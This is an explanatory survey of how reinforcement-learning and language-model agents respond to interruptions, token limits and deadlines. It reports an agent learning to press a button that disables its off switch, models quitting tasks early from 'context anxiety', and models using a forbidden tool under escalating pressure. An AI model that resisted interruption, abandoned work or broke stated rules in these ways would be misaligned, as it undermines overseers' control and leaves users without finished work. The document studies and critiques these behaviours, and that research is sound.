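A designer may want an agent neither to avoid being stopped nor to seek it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out when a learning algorithm has this property. Its example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or do the more important work of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay inside.

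One solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions instead of as part of the environment. An algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions during training, it learns to act as well as it could if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this idea to several agents.

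Q-learning has this property because its target uses the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent got to take it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually came next, so overrides lower its estimates.

In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, with γ = 0.5, a route that earns 1 point per step is worth 2 in total, and a route that earns 0.9 per step is worth 1.8. If a supervisor overrides the agent at least half the time at one place on the better route, that route is worth at most 1.75 to an agent that includes the overrides in its value estimates. Sarsa includes them, so it learns to take the worse route, while Q-learning still prefers the better one. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the override.

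The proofs require several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, but less and less often, so that its policy approaches the best one it knows.
- Overrides can't happen every time from the start. Their probability may approach 1 only gradually, because an agent that is always overridden in some state never learns what its own actions would do there.

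The guarantee also depends on how the software records each override. If it records a termination, Q-learning's target omits the value of the next state, and the agent again has a reason to avoid or seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safe. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, where the agent should prepare for the stop without resisting it.

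Leike and colleagues tested two neural-network agents in a gridworld with an off switch. The shortest route to the goal crosses a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the episode ends, losing 1 point per step. A longer route passes a button that disables the interruption.

A2C, which learns from the actions of its current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, ignored the interruptions, but only after a small change to the code. When an interruption replaced the agent's move, the update had to credit the result to the move that took place rather than the one the agent had chosen. Otherwise, the agent would have learned that its chosen move does not take it anywhere.

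### Which stops should carry a cost

A stop for a battery change has nothing to do with how the robot behaved, so it should not lower its return. The software should record the stop as a truncation and leave the length of the pause out of the return. ReBound's discount for lost time is right for a collision, but applying it to a maintenance pause would give the robot an incentive to keep people away from the switch.

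Some stops should be penalized, and correcting the label can remove their only penalty. When Kobayashi continued the value estimate past his swinging robot's failures, the robot kept overloading its motors because nothing in the reward depended on the current. His own method lowers the value after a failure whether rewards are positive or negative, and it was the only one of the three methods he tried that taught the robot to swing. A penalty for excessive current would also discourage overloading, and the designer could choose its size.

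If a failure really ends the task, the termination label is correct, but the designer still has to check the sign of the rewards. In the earlier example of the 50-step job, a penalty of just over 8 points for falling is enough to make finishing the better choice.

When a supervisor can make an emergency stop, the penalty should be for the harm where possible, such as excessive speed near a person. Penalizing the stop itself gives the agent an incentive to prevent it by any means, including disabling the button. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), which models a human observer who can end the episode, argues that avoiding termination and earning reward are aligned, because a longer episode brings more reward. That holds only if the agent can't prolong the episode in ways the observer would object to.

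An explicit penalty is also easier to control than one that comes from the label. For a robot earning 1 point per step, a false termination removes 99 points of expected future reward at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. This penalty grows as the agent learns to earn more, shrinks near a real deadline, and can change sign if someone subtracts a constant from every reward. A 10-point penalty in the reward function stays at 10 points. To find hidden penalties, a designer can repeat the Lunar Lander test by setting the explicit penalty for a stop to zero, retraining, and checking whether the agent still avoids stops.

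## Handling token and step limits in language-model agents

Language models also train in episodes that can be cut short. A model that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it answers, and the training software then has to score the unfinished attempt. Many current training methods have no value estimate, so they can't bootstrap at the cut-off as PPO does for the hopper.

### What counts as an episode and a time limit

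A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model answers a math question, the episode is one response, the state is the question plus the text so far, and each token is an action. When the model works as an agent, for example to fix a software bug, the episode is the whole run, in which the model alternates between issuing commands and reading the results. The time limit can be a cap on tokens, steps or clock time. It can also be the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once.

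The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and is not discounted. The value of an unfinished response is then the probability that the model would go on to answer correctly. Suppose this probability is 60% when the response hits the cap. The correct target is 0 if the cap is a termination and 0.6 if it is a truncation. The PPO version of *T2SPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, follows this rule.

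As with the hopper, the right label depends on whether the limit is part of the task. The limit is part of the task if users will face the same one, but not if it only saves computing time during training.

### Why GRPO has nothing to bootstrap from

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train reasoning models, does without a value estimate. It samples several responses to the same question and compares their rewards:

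advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose a group has four correct responses that earn 1 point each, two wrong ones that earn −1, and two that reach the token limit and also earn −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the unfinished responses have an advantage of −1. Training makes all their tokens less likely, including any sound reasoning. The group average can't replace the missing value estimate at the point where a response was cut off, because it estimates the reward from the start of a response.

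Leaving out the value network saves computing power. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains that the developers also left it out because they wanted the model to learn from trial and error. An accurate value estimate would discourage a mistaken step even if the model later recovered from it.

### Scoring an unfinished run as a failure

The simplest option is to give unfinished runs the same reward as wrong answers. This teaches the model to finish within the cap, but it can also discourage good reasoning that takes longer. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques for training reasoning models, the problem is worst on complex tasks and early in training.

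A tight cap can also limit what the model learns to do. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) compares caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, combined with a reward for brevity. The model trained with the smallest cap did substantially worse on complex reasoning, while the largest cap improved performance and made responses only moderately longer.

Some developers penalize exceeding the token budget more than answering wrongly. Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that on simple checkable tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for any response that exceeds its token budget. Suppose the model has a probability p of finishing correctly within the budget and otherwise exceeds it. Continuing is then worth an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points, while giving up and submitting a wrong answer within the budget is worth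 0, so the model should give up whenever p is below 50%. If exceeding the budget earned 0 points instead, giving up would never be better than continuing.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies the same incentive in a controller that directs another model's reasoning and decides when to stop it. If the reward only penalized exceeding the budget, it would encourage the controller to quit on unsolved questions. The reward therefore also penalizes wrong answers that leave much of the budget unused, but it penalizes correct answers only when they exceed the budget.

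### Dropping unfinished runs from the update

Another option is to ignore unfinished responses when updating the model. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an improved version of GRPO, calls this overlong filtering. Adding it to plain GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, from 30% to 36%. The main setup capped responses at 20,480 tokens.

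Whether filtering out unfinished responses helps depends on the token cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports training a model in four stages with increasing caps. Filtering clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model did better when unfinished responses received a negative reward instead of being filtered out, especially on coding tests, and it also wrote more concisely. A higher cap cuts off fewer good responses, so filtering removes less noise.

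Filtering removes the penalty for exceeding the limit, so it can make responses longer. In *VL Norm* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with filtering on a number puzzle wrote the longest responses of all the versions tested, and filtering didn't improve its score.

PPO-based training software can exclude unfinished responses from the policy update, the value update or both. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) shows that excluding them from both makes the model maximize its reward among finished responses, regardless of how many it finishes.

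| | Short approach | Long approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing | 100% | 10% |
| Chance of being correct, if finished | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of being correct overall | 50% | 9% |

If the model uses each approach half the time, its average reward is 0.54 among finished responses and 0.295 among all responses. A value estimate trained only on finished responses settles at 0.54. Finished long responses exceed this estimate by 0.36 on average, while short ones fall slightly below it, so training shifts the model toward the long approach even though it fails 91% of the time.

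If the value estimate includes unfinished responses, it settles at 0.295. Short responses score about 0.2 above that on average. Finished long responses score 0.6 above it, but only one in ten long responses finishes, so the average push toward the long approach is 0.06 per attempt. Training therefore shifts the model toward the short approach, even though the policy update still ignores unfinished responses.

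Zhou and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model with 200 coding problems and a cap of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered both updates, rewards among finished responses rose while the share of unfinished responses approached 100%. Without filtering, rewards repeatedly collapsed. Filtering only the policy update gave the best overall score, although the share of unfinished responses still spiked around step 160.

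The full method also adjusts the value training for noisy rewards and uses smaller batches. Its best scores beat standard PPO by 2% to 15% on three tasks, with one training run per method and task. In GRPO, the group average plays a similar role to the value estimate, so by the same reasoning the software should keep unfinished responses in that average even if it drops them from the update.

### When an unfinished run earns full marks

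An agent can keep working after it has completed its task. For example, it may fix a bug in its first ten steps, then edit unrelated files until it runs out of steps. If the software runs the tests on the final code, the agent can still earn full reward.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a coding agent trained with compact filtering, which drops from training every run that fills the context window, reaches the maximum number of steps or takes more than 20 minutes to generate. The agent therefore learns only from runs that it ended itself, usually by submitting its work.

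In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI argues that rewarding accidental successes reinforces the aimless steps that followed them, and that requiring a submission encourages the agent to test its work first. During training with the filter, the agent wrote less per step but took more steps. The post doesn't compare this trend with a run without the filter, so the filter may not be the cause.

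Overlong filtering in math mainly removes undeserved penalties, while compact filtering also removes undeserved rewards. Before choosing either, a developer can check how many unfinished runs received a positive reward.

### Penalizing length gradually

A gradual penalty discourages long responses before they reach the cap. *DAPO* applies no penalty to responses of up to 16,384 tokens, then increases the penalty linearly to 1 point at the cap of 20,480. A correct response earns 1 point before the penalty, so one of 18,432 tokens, halfway through this range, earns 0.5. Even at the cap, a correct response earns 0 points, while a short wrong one earns −1, so giving up early never scores better than answering correctly.

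Adding this penalty raised AIME accuracy from 38% to 41%. Overlong filtering and another change were already in place, so the gain might differ without them. In the number puzzle from *VL Norm*, the same kind of penalty produced the shortest responses but didn't help, apparently because it limited the model's exploration.

Other penalties apply even to responses far below the cap. *Kimi k1.5* compares each response's length with that of other responses to the same question. The shortest correct response gets a bonus and the longest gets an equal deduction, while wrong answers can only lose points. The penalty slowed early training, so the developers first trained without it. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), part of a search agent's reward is the share of its budget left when it answers correctly, so an agent that uses 40% of its budget gets 0.6 for this part. This reward makes saving tokens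 part of the task, so the designer may have intended the agent to stop early.

### Resuming the run later

The software can also save an unfinished response and continue it in the next round of training. *Kimi k1.5* calls this method partial rollouts and uses it with context windows of up to 128,000 tokens. A response may take several rounds to finish, but its reward is then based on the actual answer, so the software doesn't need to predict what would have happened after each pause.

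The model changes between rounds, so the beginning of a long response comes from an older version of the model. The system reuses these earlier segments and can leave some of them out of the update. It also stops repetitive responses early, since they would otherwise take up computing time round after round.

Partial rollouts remove the per-round limit, but a response can still reach the overall maximum, and the developer has to decide how to score responses that do.

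### Using a value estimate before the answer exists

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) brings back the value network so that the model can learn from a response before it is finished. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens per round and 24,000 in total. At the end of a round, the method assumes that one more token would hardly change the value, so it uses the last available estimate as the value of the next state:

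V(next state) = V(last state)

With no reward yet and no discounting, the prediction error for the last token is then zero. Earlier tokens can still get credit. For example, if the estimated chance of a correct answer rises from 40% to 60% during a round, training reinforces the tokens that raised it. The method can leave the most recent tokens out of the policy update because their advantage estimates are noisy.

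The value network learns only from finished responses and their actual rewards, so its errors do not feed back into its own training as they can with bootstrapping. With Qwen2.5-32B, the method scored 62% on AIME 2024 and matched standard PPO with 60% less training time. The comparison shows that a model can learn well from unfinished responses, but most of the time saved comes from not waiting for the longest ones.

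### Training for different budgets

A model trained with one rigid token budget may keep using shortened reasoning on hard problems even when it has more tokens available. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this "length-overfitting" but gives no measurements of it.

The developers' remedy, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it stays within a budget based on the lengths of earlier correct answers. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the other phase, the model can use the maximum length. Toggle cut token use by 25% to 30% with little effect on test scores.

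In 2026, several developers made the budget part of the model's input, much as a time-aware robot receives its remaining time. Raschka describes Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab that receives a requested effort level between 0 and 1. Its training penalizes each token more at low effort than at high effort. DeepSeek V4 has separate reasoning modes, trained with different context windows and length penalties.

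NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer from incomplete reasoning by cutting reasoning examples short at random points while keeping the original final answers. Software can therefore stop the model's reasoning at a chosen limit and still get an answer. Unlike a penalty for exceeding a limit, this training prepares the model for a stop it can't control.

### Context anxiety in a coding agent

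Models can also react to limits that are still far away. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes this in the company's coding agent, Devin, after it switched to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the context window filled, the model summarized its progress and moved more quickly to finish. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete because it apparently judged the limit to be near, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", which doesn't require the model to feel anything.

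The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and gave precise but wrong numbers. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop it from finishing early, so the developers repeated them at the end. Turning on a context window of 1 million tokens while capping actual use at 200,000 worked well. At 150,000 tokens, the model then appeared to have 850,000 left, although the cap was only 50,000 away.

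This is good evidence that the apparent limit affected the model's behavior, since the actual cap was still 200,000 tokens. But Cognition gives no numbers for the effect and describes no controlled comparison. The trick also hides the real limit from the model, so if the surrounding software doesn't save or summarize the work before that limit, the run can stop before the model has a chance to prepare.

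### The Tower of Hanoi experiments

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied the problem by testing six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the answer's length roughly doubles with each extra disk. The models had to list every move for puzzles with 2 to 12 disks.

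Other language models searched the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers also asked each model afterwards to estimate the length of its answer. Models overestimated the length by 24% on average when their reasoning contained such a statement and underestimated it by 19% when it didn't.

Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when a model expressed worry, after accounting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers that included such statements used 54% more tokens. The share of failures in which a model gave up because of length, rather than attempting the puzzle and getting it wrong, varied widely.

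| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The worry was partly justified. Igbinedion and colleagues say all the puzzles fit within the models' output limits, but their own figures contradict this for the two Claude models. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves at about 25 tokens each, or about 102,000 tokens in total, which exceeds the models' 64,000-token limit. For DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, the same solution takes about 53,000 of the 60,000 tokens allowed, which leaves little room for reasoning.

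These puzzles make up about 35% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures. Even if all of them were counted as context anxiety in the table, about 59% of its other failures would still be in that category. So this model does have the problem at lengths that fit, but the 73.4% figure may overstate how common it is.

The design also can't show that worry caused the failures. A model that is already struggling may be more likely both to mention length and to fail, even among puzzles with the same number of disks. The length estimates came after the answer and covered only the final list of moves, so they don't show what the model expected before it gave up. The detector was also unreliable for individual responses. Compared with the consensus of three human raters, it missed 20% of cases and wrongly flagged 21% of the rest, though the raters often disagreed with each other.

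Accuracy was also lower when models expressed worry in a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid. But correct answers with such statements were shorter, not longer as in the Tower of Hanoi, so extra token use may not be a general feature of context anxiety.

### Training the worry away

Igbinedion and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of successful reasoning that contained no stated worry about length. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. The rate of detected worry fell from 28% to 12% with five disks and from 63% to 34% with seven.

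Accuracy improved much less, from 76.7% to 83.3% with five disks and from 3.3% to 6.7% with seven. These percentages are consistent with 30 puzzles per level, which would mean only two more correct answers with five disks and one more with seven. A control model trained on all correct examples, including those with stated worry, fell to 46.7% with five disks. Filtering the examples therefore greatly affected the fine-tuning results, even though the gain over the original model was small.

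Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the smallest path-finding grids from 3.3% to 30%. The control reached 23.3%, so most of this gain would have occurred without filtering out the worried examples. The results show that training can change how often a model mentions length and gives up, but they don't explain how the original behavior arose.

### Models that compact their context early

A model can also run short of context during a long task. Agent software often responds with compaction, which replaces part of the history with a summary. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) studies four models that decide when to compact their context. Each model could see how full its context was and could retrieve the original text after replacing it.

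Three models started compacting their context much earlier when the researchers removed an instruction to consider compaction only when the context was 85% full. On 90 questions about US government finances, with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% full, down from 84% with the instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 83% to 40% with a limit of 256,000. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction, but without it started at a median of 16% with a limit of 128,000. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

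Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety, but they measure when a model compacts rather than looking for statements of worry. Early compaction isn't necessarily a mistake, since a smaller context takes less computation to process and may help a model find what matters. It did lower scores at limits of 128,000 tokens and above, where Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the software compacted automatically at 80% full. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. The test had only 90 questions, so 8 points is about seven answers.

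With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the software warned each model when its context was nearly full. Opus usually gave its final answer at that point, while the others mostly compacted their context and continued. The easiest first step for a developer is to state when compaction should begin, then check whether the model compacts or finishes early.

### Whether training causes context anxiety

No direct evidence links context anxiety to how training treated truncated runs. A link is plausible because a penalty for exceeding the limit can make giving up the better choice, as the Kimi K3 example shows. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3's penalty may have taught it to save tokens even when it has room, but they present this as a conjecture and don't know how the four models were trained.

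*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* provides the closest evidence. It describes length-overfitting, which links rigid budgets during training to short reasoning later. It doesn't show that these models misjudge their remaining tokens, abandon tasks or compact their context early. Models may also learn to say that an answer is too long from human text or from examples written by other models.

To test this directly, researchers could train copies of the same model that differ only in how the software scores runs that hit the cap, then give each copy tasks that fit comfortably within its limit and count how often it gives up. Until someone does this, a developer whose model stops too early could reasonably try changing how truncated runs are scored, but this hasn't been shown to fix the problem.

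### Showing the model a token countdown

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows a model a running countdown of roughly how many tokens it has left. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for everything the model does in response to one user message. The countdown serves the same purpose as the remaining-time input for a robot.

The countdown includes the model's reasoning, commands and answers, and the tool results it reads. Suppose the budget is 100,000 tokens. The model uses 5,000 on reasoning and a command, which leaves 95,000. The command returns 2,800 tokens of results and the model writes another 4,000, so 88,200 remain. The developer's software sends the whole conversation again with each request, but text the model has already seen doesn't count twice.

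The token budget is advisory. The model should use it to pace itself and finish properly, but it can go over if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive. A separate setting, max_tokens, enforces a hard limit on each request by cutting off the response. An agent with 60,000 tokens left in its budget can therefore still stop mid-sentence if max_tokens is too low.

The countdown can also be misleading in two situations. If the developer's own software summarizes the history, the countdown restarts from the full total unless the software passes on the remaining budget. A new user message is supposed to bring a fresh budget, but the countdown currently still includes earlier messages that remain in the context, so a model may start a new task with much of its budget apparently spent.

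Anthropic recommends measuring how many tokens typical tasks use without a budget, then starting with a budget near the 99th percentile. Its documentation gives no accuracy results, so it is unclear whether an accurate countdown reduces context anxiety. A developer can test this by running the same tasks with several displayed budgets, all large enough for the tasks, while keeping the hard limit fixed. Lower budgets are meant to save some tokens, but a drop in completed tasks suggests that the model is stopping too soon.

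## Testing language models with announced endings and deadlines

A language-model agent that breaks a rule at step 48 of a 50-step task may be responding to the deadline. It may also have lost track of the rule after 47 steps, or met an obstacle that comes late in the task. Each of these would produce more violations near the end, so a rise in violations isn't enough to identify the cause.

To isolate the effect of a deadline, a researcher has to make sure the model knows when the task ends, change the deadline while keeping everything else fixed, and compare late behavior with early behavior. If the model follows a rule at step 48 of a 100-step task but breaks it at step 98, the remaining time is the likely cause. Most published tests meet only some of these conditions.

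### Why a known last round matters in a repeated game

The most common test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the usual version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore scores more points in a single round, whatever the other player does. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, because the other player can retaliate against a defection in later rounds.

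When players know which round is last, neither can retaliate after it, so a player who wants points should defect in that round. If both players in a ten-round game see this, nothing they do in round 9 can change what happens in round 10, so they should defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the first round. This is backward induction again, but with two players it also depends on what each expects the other to do.

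Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, always defecting earns 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds then defecting in the tenth earns 32, the highest possible score. A player who expects the opponent to reciprocate should therefore defect only in the last round, much like the hopper that leaps just before its time limit.

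If the game ends at random, players don't know which round is the last. Suppose the game continues with probability c after each round, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 3/(1 − c) points, and defecting throughout earns an average of 5 + c/(1 − c). Cooperating earns more if c is above 50%.

### Cooperation in the last of ten rounds

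*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The prompt gave the total number of rounds, and the models could see the full history of play. The analysis of endings covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from games where players can cooperate, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time through round 9, and never in round 10. Its stated reasoning also changed, from often mentioning "trust" and "reputation" to using words such as "strategic" and "defect". Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round 1 and 57% of the time in round 10. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in a known final round.

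The Gemini result is good evidence of an end-of-episode effect. Gemini played against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, which respond to earlier moves and not to when the game ends, so its opponents are unlikely to have caused a sudden drop to zero.

The result for Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not apply backward induction to these choices. Its cooperation rate fell from nearly 100% to 57%, but not necessarily because of the deadline. Over all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. If about 60% of its opponents cooperated in round 9, these rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round 10. It is therefore more useful to compare rounds 9 and 10 against the same opponents.

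GPT-5 Nano may reason all the way back from round 10, or it may treat every round as a separate game. Its behavior fits both explanations, and Affonso never varied the number of rounds, so the data don't show which is right. Testing the model on the same game with no fixed end would help, because only a model that reasons back from the end should then start to cooperate.

The samples for the frontier models are also small. Each model faced only scripted opponents and played each combination of game and opponent once. The number of cooperation trials per model ranged from 56 to 616. With 56 trials, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The gap between Claude and Gemini is far larger than that, but the margin matters when comparing models with similar rates.

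Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. Across all rounds, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. Developers who rely on a model's behavior near a deadline should retest it after every upgrade.

### Games that change the horizon

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, varied the ending. Four copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, while the group received 1.6 in total. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player should contribute nothing in a known last round.

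The models were all from the Qwen 2.5 family and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Teo compared three versions of the game: one with a known end, one with a stated chance of continuing, and one that didn't mention the horizon. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens per round when the game had no fixed end. The smaller models and the base models, which had no instruction tuning, played the same way whether or not the game had a fixed end.

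Even the largest model didn't change its behavior as the end approached. When the prompt explicitly identified the last round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at four of the five sampling temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are). Teo treats the exception as noise. In the human data used for comparison, contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly.

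A model can therefore respond to the type of horizon without tracking how much time is left. Teo suggests that reasoning back from the end may require a more capable model, which would fit the Gemini result. But the two studies used different games, and their models came from different developers as well as differing in size, so comparing them doesn't show that size explains the difference in results.

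In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that a match would end after each round, and included the figure in the prompt. Against the unforgiving opponent described above, cooperation is the better strategy at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. The models played differently at different settings and often mentioned the horizon when explaining their moves.

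Each main setting had only one tournament, and successful strategies became more common between its five phases. After the first phase, models at different settings faced different mixes of opponents as well as different expected match lengths. The first phase gives the cleanest comparison because every main tournament began with the same mix. Matches also had a constant chance of ending, so they had no final stretch, apart from a cap of 30 rounds that few reached. The design can show whether a model responds to how long a match is likely to continue, but not whether its behavior changes as a known end approaches.

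*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which two Gemini agents cooperate less near the end. Each agent chooses how much to produce, and its profit per unit is 15 minus the total quantity. If both act selfishly, each produces 5 units and earns 25 points. If they cooperate, each produces 3.75 units and earns about 28.

In the run that Yao and colleagues illustrate, the agents had learned to cooperate, but one raised its output to 4.5 units in round 9. In the final round, an agent produced 5.25 units, the most profitable response to a rival that produces 4.5. The researchers model this with a weight that each agent puts on its rival's profit, which falls in proportion to the number of rounds left. At a weight of 1, an agent counts its rival's profit as much as its own.

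Their own numbers fit a sudden late drop better than a steady decline. In a ten-round game, the formula gives a weight of at most 0.2 in round 9, but the agent's choice implies 0.6. In the run that shows how cooperation built up, the agents' choices imply a weight of 1 by round 5, when the formula gives at most 0.6. A single run also can't show how often this happens.

Agents told to maximize profit in only the current round settled on the selfish quantities. Agents told to maximize their total profit over a stated number of rounds changed their quantities slowly, and those that didn't know the number of rounds behaved erratically. This comparison changes both the agents' goal and their knowledge of the end, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

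### A late drop that came mostly from empty answers

A test of how language models respond to a known ending works only if the prompt tells them when the ending comes. In the corrected paper *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) reexamined their own earlier results for seven models. In one of their games, pairs of models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The first version of the paper compared their play with backward induction from a known end, but the prompt gave only the current round number, not the total. The models had no known last round to reason back from, so their cooperation didn't show whether they were capable of backward induction.

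The recorded data also showed cooperation falling to 76%, mostly because the software counted every empty answer as a defection. This decline could be mistaken for an end-of-episode effect. Each answer had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and some models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. One model, Kimi K2, returned an empty answer in 1,498 of 1,920 cases.

Among valid answers, cooperation was 94.5% in the first two rounds and 89.5% in the last five. A developer can easily make the same mistake with an agent, because its history grows during a run and may leave less room for an answer. If empty answers become more common and the software counts them as failures or violations, the result will look like a response to the deadline. Developers can avoid this by counting invalid answers separately for each step.

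The same audit shows why the wording has to stay fixed when the deadline changes. In a bluffing game, GPT-4o Mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant cases with the original prompt, but in 65% to 67% with two rewordings meant to describe the same incentives. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in about 59% of cases with all three prompts. If a researcher rewrites the instructions to add a deadline, the new wording alone could cause a change as large as GPT-4o Mini's.

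### Rule-breaking under deadline pressure

Defecting is a legal move in the games above, but other researchers have tested whether pressure makes agents break explicit rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models tasks with a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause. When asked directly, the models almost always said that they weren't allowed to use the forbidden tool.

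The software then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, and the model had up to 12 turns to act after each one. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure messages and in 46.9% with them.

All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, so the effect isn't specific to time. The time messages also don't isolate the effect of the deadline, because other details changed with it. As the stated deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour, the messages came from increasingly senior people and described larger losses from delay, greater urgency, extra resources and closer monitoring.

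The permitted tool always failed, which is a bigger problem for measuring the effect of deadlines. The model received an error message that attributed the failure to the system, and only the forbidden tool could complete the task. A model that breaks a rule in this situation may be responding to repeated failure rather than to the time left. The number of failed attempts also rose as the deadline approached, so the two effects are hard to separate.

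Longer runs also gave the model more chances to break the rule. A run without pressure messages had one round of up to 12 turns, while a run with them had up to 13 rounds, and a violation in any round counted. The table shows what would happen if every round had the same risk as the round without pressure.

| Model | Without pressure | Expected from repetition alone | With pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
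| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 25% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 38% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 47% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 39% | 77.8% |

This calculation overstates the effect of repetition, because a model may never break the rule in some scenarios, however often it gets the chance. Even so, only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds the rate that repetition could produce. For the other three, the comparison needs a control group that receives the same number of neutral messages.

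More than 90% of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. But GPT-4o often ended a round by giving up, and the next message restarted the task. A neutral message might have had a similar effect.

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) adapted three standard tests of agents, added a medical scenario, and created conflicts between the user's goal and a rule. In some cases, no plan could satisfy both, and the correct response was to refuse and explain why. The table shows the average share of rules each agent kept and the share of tasks in which it succeeded. An agent succeeded if it reached the goal, even by breaking a rule.

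| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
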